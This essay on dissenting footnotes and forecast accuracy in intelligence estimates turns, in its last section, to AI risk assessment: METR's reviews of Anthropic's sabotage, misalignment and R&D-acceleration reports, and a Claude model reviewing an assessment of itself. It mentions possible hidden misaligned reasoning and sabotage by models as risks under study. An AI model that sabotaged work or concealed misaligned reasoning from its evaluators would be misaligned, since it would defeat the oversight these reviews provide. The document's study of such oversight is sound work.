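Political support gave the officer for Cyber a much larger audience than a two-paragraph minority view normally gets. He had moderate confidence that China took some small steps, and he agreed that nothing suggested interference with voting. The White House left both points out of its fact sheet and argued for a claim he had expressly declined to make.

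Zulauf's report also suggests that leaders' support can make colleagues more hostile to a minority view. Some China analysts were reluctant to offer evidence because they expected officials to use it to support policies the analysts opposed. An administration that publicly wants one answer thus makes it harder for analysts to treat that answer fairly, even when they would otherwise have found some truth in it. The August 2020 assessment shows that the officer's position was not far from what the NIC had accepted.

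Unwelcome majority judgments were left unchanged. Ratcliffe did not overrule the analysts in January 2021, and the NIC did not reverse its conclusion on Venezuela in April 2025. Instead, the consequences were lost posts and security clearances. Besides dismissing Collins and Langan-Riekhof, Gabbard revoked 37 security clearances in August 2025, including that of a leading Russia expert, and the DNI's office removed at least 21 senior analysts in June 2026, Bower and colleagues report. The staff cuts under Bill Pulte, the acting DNI that summer, had other stated reasons, so not every removal was a punishment for analysis.

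Smith's rule of 1950 protects dissenters but not the people who write the main text. It does give a director who disagrees with the main text an honest way to say so. If Gabbard thought that Venezuela controlled the gang, she could have stated this as her own judgment and let the agencies dissent, or added a letter as Ratcliffe did. Readers would then have known who believed what. Kent's request would instead have put her office's preferred wording under the analysts' names.

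### Fewer joint assessments

The same week as the dismissals, Gabbard moved the NIC from CIA buildings to her own office's buildings. The CIA then stopped co-writing the NIC's assessments, Banco and Landay reported in November 2026. The NIC had relied heavily on CIA analysts, especially on Iran and Russia. The break followed one of the worst disputes in decades between the CIA and the DNI's office, which flared up when Gabbard's office revoked the clearances. The White House chief of staff had to step in several times.

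Officials disagree about how much damage this did. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the NIC's work. The DNI's office said the number of assessments was close to its historical trend, but two people familiar with the matter told Banco and Landay that production had slowed. The CIA continued to share intelligence and help with some reports, and it has since resumed co-writing some. Another American official said that Gabbard had not used the NIC but that Jay Clayton, the current DNI, recognises its value.

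Two former officials and a serving one, all anonymous, also said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not identify the subjects, and their accounts cannot show how common this is. But such self-censorship would be hard to detect later, because an analyst who never writes the unwelcome judgment leaves no footnote, email or rejected draft for an ombudsman or a Senate committee to find.

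Morgan Muir, a former deputy DNI, told Banco and Landay that weakening the places where agencies coordinate lets each official pick a favourite source. An agency can record a dissent only if a joint text exists. Five current and former officials said that by November 2026, while the administration was considering new strikes on Iran, the NIC had produced no assessment focused on the war there.

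## Does formal dissent improve accuracy or spread the blame?

The recent shortage of joint assessments matters more if dissents are useful. Dissents might make estimates more accurate, because people check their reasoning when a colleague disagrees, or they might mainly protect the agencies that write them from blame. No published study appears to have tested this directly by comparing the accuracy of dissents with that of the majority judgments they opposed. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from experiments on small groups of students.

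### Kent's validity studies

In April 1955 the agency heads approved a plan to check whether old estimates had been right. Kent's office already wrote post-mortems, but these only listed gaps in the evidence. Under the new plan, when an estimate came up for revision, the agencies that had contributed to it sent in critiques, and the Board of National Estimates combined them into a "validity study". By 1962 the Board had produced nearly 150 of these studies, covering more than 200 estimates.

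Most reviewers found that the main conclusions had held up, but they could be blunt about errors. The agencies had judged that a settlement in Algeria within twelve months was slightly more likely than not. In August 1957 reviewers wrote that this was wrong, partly because the estimators had overrated France's willingness to face the situation. In 1958 Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, reviewed more than eighty estimates on the Soviet Union. He found hundreds of sound judgments and three serious errors, including the failure to foresee the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe. He thought the worst mistakes came from a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change.

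The reviewers gave no percentages and seem to have had no common standard for calling a judgment valid. They were also grading their own work. Kent's more basic complaint was that grading an old estimate required knowing what had really happened, and often his staff could compare it only with a newer estimate. He admitted that they were relieved when the agency heads let the reviews lapse, probably late in 1962. In the 1970s officials tried keeping a running score of one year's political forecasts. Half of the events were never resolved, many of the others happened only roughly as forecast, and the officials judged the exercise futile.

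The British had run into the same difficulty in 1951, when the JIC reviewed 36 of its assessments of Communist intentions. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, reports that the reviewers counted 25 as correct, three as wrong and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". They admitted that the JIC had sometimes worded its judgments loosely enough to leave a wide margin of error. It had also missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion.

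Abbot Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), explained why he had given up on a complete score. The estimates since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them so easy that even a score of 95 per cent would mean little. Many could not be checked because they depended on a condition that never came about, as with Dulles's forecast about arms for Israel. An estimate could also mislead readers even if no sentence in it was wrong. Smith's example was the 1962 estimate on Cuba, which nowhere stated that the Soviet Union would "probably" not install missiles there but left an unmistakable impression that it would not. He thought its drafters had wanted to convey that missiles were unlikely but the danger was grave enough to prepare for, and he supposed that a reviewer would have scored even that version as wrong.

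These objections are strong against scoring every sentence but weaker against scoring only the dissents. Somebody thought each footnoted judgment important and doubtful enough to dispute, so a reviewer who looked only at those judgments would leave out most of the easy ones. Abbot Smith mentioned the footnotes but did not propose reviewing only the disputed judgments. Many of these would still have no clear outcome, and dissenters who wrote only that the evidence did not support the text, as Carlin complained they often did, left no rival forecast to score.

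### Forecasts with numbers

Another fault of counting right and wrong answers is that it can reward analysts for hiding doubt. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) gives the example of an analyst in spring 2012 who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will survive the year in power. Suppose she earns a point for naming the right outcome. If she predicts flatly that he will stay, she can expect 0.6 points. If she instead divides her point 60–40 between the two outcomes, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. An agency under the same rule would have no reason to warn of an unlikely disaster.

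Researchers avoid this with the Brier score. They take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result and average it over many forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The analyst gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

The most thorough use of such scores in intelligence is Mandel and Barnes (2014), *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, which studied fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit from March 2005 to December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each unconditional forecast a probability out of ten. The finished reports omitted these numbers. Two experts from outside the unit later judged whether the forecast events had happened.

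Of 3,881 judgments, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,514 of those had a numerical probability, a clear outcome and complete data. In 94 per cent of these, the Canadian analysts rated the actual outcome as more likely than not, and their Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Leaving out vague forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes tested this in two ways. The score remained good, worsening to 0.090 when they added the forecasts with unclear outcomes and to 0.097 when they treated forecasts with words such as "could" as fifty-fifty.

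The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes pushed each forecast one step further from the middle of the scale, so that a nine-in-ten chance became certainty, the average gap between the forecasts and what happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that people who have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials think harder and hedge more. They did not vary that pressure, so this is only a plausible guess, but it fits Kent's admission that chairmen made sentences less sharp to accommodate potential dissenters.

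Mandel and Barnes also tested Smith's suspicion that most judgments are too easy. In a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they found that the reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest. They could score only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts, largely because the others were worded too imprecisely. Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014), in *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, included reports by interdepartmental committees, which are closer to an American estimate, and again found high accuracy and excessive caution overall.

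*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, and that the Canadian forecasts it examines lose much of theirs if readers supply their own meanings for words such as "likely". Riehle reports that the US DNI's graders normally skip the one standard in Directive 203 that concerns accurate judgments. They did test it in a 2016 review of naval intelligence, which found that about 87 per cent of the wider intelligence community's forecasts were accurate, against 56 per cent of the navy's. However, 45 per cent of all the judgments were too unclear to test.

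MITRE, a research organisation that works for the American government, quotes analysts who object that a forecast may fail because policymakers acted on it. If the government reads a warning of a coup and prevents the coup, the warning looks wrong. This makes some forecasts hard to judge, but it applies to dissents and majority judgments alike, so the two could still be compared.

### How many dissents a fair test would need

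A few famous cases cannot show whether dissenters are usually right. In a hypothetical series of questions, the main text always puts the chance of an event at 70 per cent and a footnote always puts it at 40. The events happen 60 per cent of the time, so the main text is closer. The table gives the Brier score for each question, where lower is better.

| | Main text (70%) | Footnote (40%) |
|---|---|---|
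| The event happens | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| It does not happen | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Average in the long run | 0.25 | 0.28 |

After ten questions, the footnote would still score better by luck about 37 per cent of the time. A reviewer would need about 380 questions for the main text's advantage to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Nobody has collected that many disputed judgments, but doing so is not impossible. One small Canadian division produced about four times as many scorable forecasts in under seven years.

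The dissents people remember are also a poor sample. Investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster, when some dissenter is likely to have been right, but they rarely examine dissents from estimates that proved correct. The Air Force's footnotes on Soviet missiles are well known mainly because the missile gap became an election issue. A fair test would start with every dissent from a given period, whatever happened afterwards.

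### Real dissenters and assigned ones

Psychologists have been able to run the comparisons that agencies have not. Charlan Nemeth, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued from the 1980s onwards that a dissenting minority can help a group even when it is wrong, because those who hear it think more widely about the problem. For intelligence agencies, the question is whether someone assigned to dissent has the same effect.

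*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. People came up with more and better ideas after hearing the sincere dissenter than after any of the three. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found signs that a devil's advocate led listeners to think of more arguments for the opinion they already held. Perhaps they felt they had now considered the other side. Both experiments measured the thinking that dissent provoked, not the accuracy of forecasts.

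A devil's advocate may still be better than no critic at all. Charles Schwenk's *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (1990) pooled earlier experiments. People made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received only the recommendation. Schwenk found no such clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a complete rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Team B's report, with its own theory of Soviet aims, was closer to dialectical inquiry, while the contrarians who examined the evidence on the Syrian reactor worked more like devil's advocates.

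In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates, and gave each member different facts about them. The task had a right answer, but members could work it out only by combining their facts. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members began by disagreeing did so significantly more often, even when none of them had started with the right candidate. Disagreement helped because members discussed the candidates for longer and shared more of what each of them knew.

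Later research offers stronger evidence for the problem than for the remedy. *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Group discussion mostly covered what every member already knew. Direct replications of Nemeth's comparison with devil's advocates are much harder to find, so her result deserves less confidence than its fame suggests.

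An agency differs from a group of three students in ways that probably matter. The students are strangers who take part for about an hour, with no budget or promotion at stake, and they formed their opinions only minutes earlier. An agency may have defended its view for ten years. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, came somewhat closer to real conditions by recruiting 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. When groups looked for further information, they tended to prefer information that supported their favourite option. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. However, the participants worked on an invented case and had no superior to report to.

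Groups in the hidden-profile experiments also always have enough facts between them to find the answer, whereas intelligence agencies usually cannot know whether they do. The experiments apply best when agencies hold different evidence, as when the Energy Department knew about Iraqi rockets and the CIA knew about Iraqi purchasing networks. They apply poorly to the Abbottabad debate, because everyone there had the same material.

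Dissent also comes earlier in the laboratory, while the group is still making up its mind. By the time an agency takes a footnote, the argument is nearly over and the chairman wants to isolate the difference and move on. If dissent improves accuracy by making others search harder, most of the benefit should come during coordination, and a printed footnote shows only that some argument took place. An agency that decides on its footnote early and stops arguing might even reduce the benefit.

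### Do structured techniques work?

After 2004 the agencies relied heavily on procedures that are supposed to make analysts consider alternatives even when nobody disagrees. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst should favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, because evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help to choose between them. ACH is meant to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

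The agencies adopted such methods largely on the advice of respected insiders. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) criticizes them for relying on this advice instead of systematic testing, and suggests that some of the methods may make analysis worse. Later tests give the paper some support. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with others from the same intake who had not. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use ACH or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps, and its effect on confirmation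 bias was mixed.

One reason may be that ACH is meant to correct confirmation bias, which most analysts don't have. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, a study that includes an experiment with Dutch military analysts, cites the British experiments as showing little of this bias. Some analysts seemed to weigh evidence in a more sophisticated way than ACH prescribes. The committees that blamed groupthink for the Iraq estimate may therefore have been wrong to expect a technique like ACH to fix it, since an organisation can fail to ask whether the weapons exist even when its individual analysts have little bias.

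In the 2018 experiment, combining several analysts' answers improved accuracy. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts. The two steps together cut the average error by 61 per cent. This worked because the analysts expressed their disagreement in numbers, so their individual mistakes partly cancelled out. A footnote that says the evidence is not compelling can't be averaged this way because it gives no probability.

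Other research suggests that it helps to let people see one another's reasons. Tetlock (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, reports on a two-year forecasting tournament in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Forecasters who shared information and discussed their reasons in teams did better than others, as did those trained in probability. *Individuals vs. BARD* tested software that helps a small group map causes and evidence and revise the map together. The groups solved probability puzzles much better than individuals using ordinary office tools, but they had both more people and better software, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed.

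The American agencies have also run an internal prediction market, where officials trade on whether events will happen and the price serves as a probability. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found it more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Because the reports described likelihood in words, the study relied on experienced analysts to estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* replied that those analysts' own forecasts had been about as accurate as the market's, so the comparison may have shown mainly how much accuracy readers lose when reports use words. A market price also doesn't give policymakers the reasons behind a forecast.

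### Who takes the blame

The case against footnotes is partly that agencies may use them to protect themselves. Thomas Fingar, a former chairman of the NIC whom Riehle quotes, joked that Washington recognises only "policy success and intelligence failure". Agencies that expect to be blamed have reason to dissent, because they can point to the footnote if the estimate proves wrong, and hardly anyone will remember it if the dissent proves wrong instead. An agency could in principle dissent towards the worst case every year and be sure of being right eventually.

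Dissents can also give the person who signs the estimate an excuse. The 1950 rule made the director answerable for the main text, but a director who has printed every objection can claim afterwards to have warned the reader. A list of agency positions, like the one on the origins of COVID-19, records a split honestly but weakens accountability further, because no one answers for the whole.

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the classic argument about how readers use dissent in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He was sceptical of "multiple advocacy", the proposal that a leader should hear every serious view from a capable advocate. Even if it works, he argued, it may only make the ambiguity of the evidence plainer, and a leader can then pick whichever respectable opinion suits him and cite experts in support. He also thought that permanent devil's advocates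 would become a ritual, because colleagues would learn to listen politely and carry on. He did not reject such devices, but he thought that no reorganisation would abolish intelligence failure.

In Rovner's case studies, when agencies read ambiguous evidence differently, policymakers take up the reading that confirms their beliefs and disregard the others. Once leaders have defended a policy in public, analysts who disagree lose influence. Some writers think it is useful for rival agencies to have rival political patrons because the competition will expose bad arguments. Rovner doubts it, because a department that conceded an argument to a rival would be admitting that its own intelligence service was inferior.

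Betts and Rovner's argument explains the White House's use of the China dissent in July 2026 better than it explains Iraq. In 2002 the administration wanted the majority's answer, and an estimate without footnotes would have suited it just as well. Readers disregard unanimous judgments too. Riehle recalls that in October 1990 the NIC correctly predicted the violent break-up of Yugoslavia. Two of the most senior officials concerned, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, considered themselves experts on the country and did not want to believe the prediction, and the estimate had little effect on policy.

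Rovner proposes keeping estimates secret. In every case he studied, leaders manipulated intelligence after the estimates became a subject of public debate, and they would gain less by bending estimates that stayed secret. Mike McConnell, the DNI, tried this in October 2007 by declaring a moratorium on publishing summaries, but dropped it just over a month later to publish the one on Iran. Rovner concedes that voters cannot judge a policy if they never see the intelligence behind it. As the Iraq case illustrates, officials can also describe a secret estimate in speeches however they like, while the dissenters named in it cannot answer them in public.

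Defenders of footnotes can accept most of this criticism and still argue that a named dissent is the only kind anyone can check, as Senate investigators did with the footnotes on Iraq. A named record would also eventually show whether an agency dissents often and badly. But dissenters can be held accountable this way only if they wrote something definite. Friedman and Zeckhauser also point out that dissents can get far less space than the main view, as in the Iraq estimate, where INR's two paragraphs came after 42 paragraphs of key judgments. They examined 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994 and argue that estimates tend to favour one possibility and treat the alternatives briefly.

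William Casey, director of central intelligence under President Reagan, tried to deal with this by having his staff edit the dissents. Herbert Meyer, who helped run the NIC under Casey, describes the practice in *The Big Secret of that Leaked NIE* (American Thinker, 2006). Casey told him to make every dissent as clear as possible, so that the president would understand what the dissenting agency believed and why it disagreed with the majority. At one meeting, the head of State Department intelligence gave a rambling argument that a revolution the others predicted would not happen. Casey called it the stupidest thing he had ever heard and ordered Meyer to print it exactly as the man had stated it.

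Meyer was writing on a conservative opinion site in defense of his own work, and the same instructions gave him considerable power. Before an agency dissented, he had to decide whether its judgment rested on the facts or on institutional bias, and if he thought it was bias, press the agency to change it. An editor with strong opinions could easily mistake an unwelcome reading of the evidence for bias. Many CIA analysts thought Casey had such opinions, and Rovner records their accusation that he wanted to turn the agencies into a propaganda mill for the administration. Editing for clarity is safer when the dissenter approves the final wording, as Kent's custom more or less ensured.

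## How AI risk assessments record disagreement

An American intelligence agency that dissents from an estimate has staff who can defend the point the following year, but most people who dispute assessments of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have no such backing. Governments have appointed panels of individual experts, who write a report together and then return to their own jobs. The companies that build the most capable systems write risk reports about themselves, and some let outsiders read the evidence and publish an opinion on it.

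### Panels of individuals

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a national estimate on AI. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the newest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), and the writers had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which "provided technical feedback only", according to the report's list of contributors.

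Bengio's position resembles that of the Director of Central Intelligence under Smith's rule of 1950, because the governments' nominees can argue with the text but cannot outvote its writers. Smith's rule also entitled every agency head to a dissenting footnote, but the AI panel's provision for dissent is weaker. According to a notice from the UK government, which commissioned the report, contributors should try to reach consensus, and the report "can" note dissenting views if they still differ (*International AI Safety Report*, 2024). The 1992 American law on estimates similarly lets the National Intelligence Council decide when to include an alternative view.

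The writers must also acknowledge where and why the wider community of experts disagrees. A reader can therefore learn that researchers are divided on a question but not which contributors take which side, much as the British Joint Intelligence Committee described rival interpretations without naming their supporters. Omitting the names does less harm in a survey of published research, where readers can look up the studies on each side, than when contributors have read the same studies and disagree about how worried to be.

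In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and the first was due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Unless the panel's rules give members a right to a separate opinion, a member who rejects part of the summary has to bargain for one, as Feynman did. That member would have less leverage than Feynman, who could threaten to withhold a famous signature from a report with only thirteen signatories.

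For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), researchers surveyed 272 experts instead of negotiating a joint judgment. The experts rated 24 AI risks in three anonymous rounds, and could see one another's ratings and reasons and change their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but the main results are averages, which can hide disagreement. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, by late 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. The average would be the same if half of them had answered 5 per cent and the other half 38. The researchers published their data, so anyone can look for such a split, but because the answers are anonymous, nobody can ask a particular expert to defend one.

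### Reviews of company risk reports

A company's report on its own risks is like an intelligence estimate that one agency writes without having to coordinate it with the others. Since 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let outsiders review some of its reports. The main reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access to the models and free use of them, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

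METR's reviews record dissent under a regular heading, "Areas of disagreement". METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that there was little risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Under this heading, it added that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely but said it had slightly lowered its confidence in the conclusion. Readers of intelligence estimates could rarely tell from an agency's footnote how much its objection mattered to the main judgment. METR (2026) used the same heading in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

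In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Given only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. The Energy Department had similarly accepted in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme while rejecting the CIA's main evidence.

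Anthropic then planned to correct the report, which could have made METR's review look mistaken. Carlin described drafters who removed footnotes this way, by softening the disputed sentence. METR wrote an updated review for the corrected text, but it also published its original review, which it recommended that readers use. The objection therefore stayed on the record after Anthropic had dealt with part of it.

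### A dispute over a factor of two

METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. If models help to build better models, their abilities could grow faster than people can test them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the secret evidence.

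In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

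METR replied on 5 November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

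Anthropic's public sentence was not false, because it matched the company's best guess. But the company left out its doubt, as American officials did in October 2002 when they removed "we judge" from the public paper on Iraq. The doubt mattered because the estimate was close to the threshold. An expected speed-up also counts under the policy, so saying that progress had "not yet" doubled did not show that the company was below the threshold.

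METR published its own estimate on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Scores on the company's version of an index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above two.

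Other defensible ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR settled on about two, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Brinsa attributes this judgment to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so a minority seems to have disagreed.

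The public numbers alone are too uncertain to show that Anthropic was wrong in August. METR relied more on other evidence, most of which Anthropic removed before publication. METR admitted that much of the other evidence had several plausible interpretations.

That week the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but on 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It therefore accepted METR's view of the threshold without conceding that the August figure was too low. METR's review may have had little to do with the change, since the first filing came before the review.

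METR published its judgment on the July models 113 days after the date the judgment covered. If progress had doubled in speed, the company had by then made progress that would have taken about seven and a half months at the old rate. Revising its estimate of Soviet forces once a year was enough for Kent's office because missile bases took years to build.

### What outsiders may see and publish

METR's terms have changed from one engagement to the next. The table compares the terms of three engagements with those OpenAI announced in November 2026.

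| | What outsiders could see | What the company could do to the text | What outsiders could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data, staff and the private risk report | Redact any non-public information | Whether the findings depended on redacted evidence |
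| Anthropic's terms for METR staff, October 2026 | About what its own risk staff see | Redact narrow categories, with no veto | Whether the redactions were justified |
| OpenAI's terms for four assessors, November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays | Their own findings |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under the weakest of these terms. They signed the review, and changed only minor wording and some of their method after hearing from Anthropic. Anthropic didn't use its power to veto the review, but that power still mattered because writers who know their host can stop publication may choose milder words from the start.

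A few days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had promised a better arrangement, with employee-like access for a METR team. It said it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes the main terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it does not reveal what the company removed.

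The assessment of research speed began two months before that announcement, and METR described a wider right, covering any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible safety reason if faster progress is dangerous, but a company protecting its lead would want the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a given redaction.

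OpenAI described its arrangement with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request redactions or a delay. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that engineers have not yet fixed, but any delay makes a report less useful when its findings can be out of date within a few months. A request is weaker than a veto, but an assessor that wants to come back next year has a reason to agree to it.

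These reviews resemble the outside commission more than any other earlier form. Like the Rumsfeld commissioners, METR's staff studied secret material after the official authors had finished and published a summary under their own name. But Congress gave the commissioners their mandate by law, and the intelligence agencies could not withdraw it. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners regulators place in large banks, but those examiners also have legal authority, while METR is there by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which METR gave the participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a "silent exit option". If companies can leave without publicity, readers of the final report can't know whether one with worse results did.

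The agency footnote is a poorer match because an agency could collect its own intelligence, while METR mostly cannot collect its own evidence. It can test released models, but only the company can show it unreleased ones. Access to the unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support a claim that progress had not sped up much, apart from one jump, and that the internal models made the acceleration visible. A footnote also appears in the same document as the judgment it disputes, whereas METR's review came out more than two months after Anthropic's report, on a different website.

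### Disagreement inside the companies

No major AI company is known to publish a minority opinion from the staff who approve its risk assessments. Anthropic came closest in October 2025, when it published its pilot report on sabotage risk with two reviews, one by METR and one from inside the company. For the February 2026 report, METR received an internal review as non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). An internal review published with the report can work like an agency footnote, but its writers have the same employer as the people they criticise.

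Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR disputed, includes an unusual review by Claude, one of the models it assesses. The review is about two pages long and follows the company's assessment of the danger that its models are misaligned. It resembles a red team's review, except that Claude is reviewing an assessment of itself. If Claude were misaligned, it would have a reason to approve a reassuring report, so its approval is very weak evidence that the report is right. Its objections could still be useful, because people can check an argument without trusting whoever made it.

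Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who help choose its directors. The trust can ask for an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August report.

### Importing dissent channels and rival teams

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a hypothetical US government takeover of the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses people at every mental task. Technical staff could report safety concerns, and managers would have to resolve each one, not just record it. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. The law would protect staff who reasonably believed that speaking up made a catastrophe less likely. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress,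 could stop the project from training a new model.

The duty to resolve objections is the strongest part of this design. Brian Jones, the British weapons analyst, might have seen the missing report in 2002 if his superiors had had such a duty. Anonymity is harder to achieve. Colleagues in a small team can often guess who objected, and a surrogate may be unable to answer technical questions. The design also depends on a board with power from Congress. A private company has no equivalent, so whoever resolves the objection works for the firm that wants to release the model.

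Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports at regular intervals, after a set increase in computing power (adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The last two triggers suit AI better than fixed dates, because reports come more often when the technology advances faster. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British policy institute GovAI, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. A quarterly report would have been only a little quicker than METR's review of the July models, so a serious warning would have to go through the escalation route.

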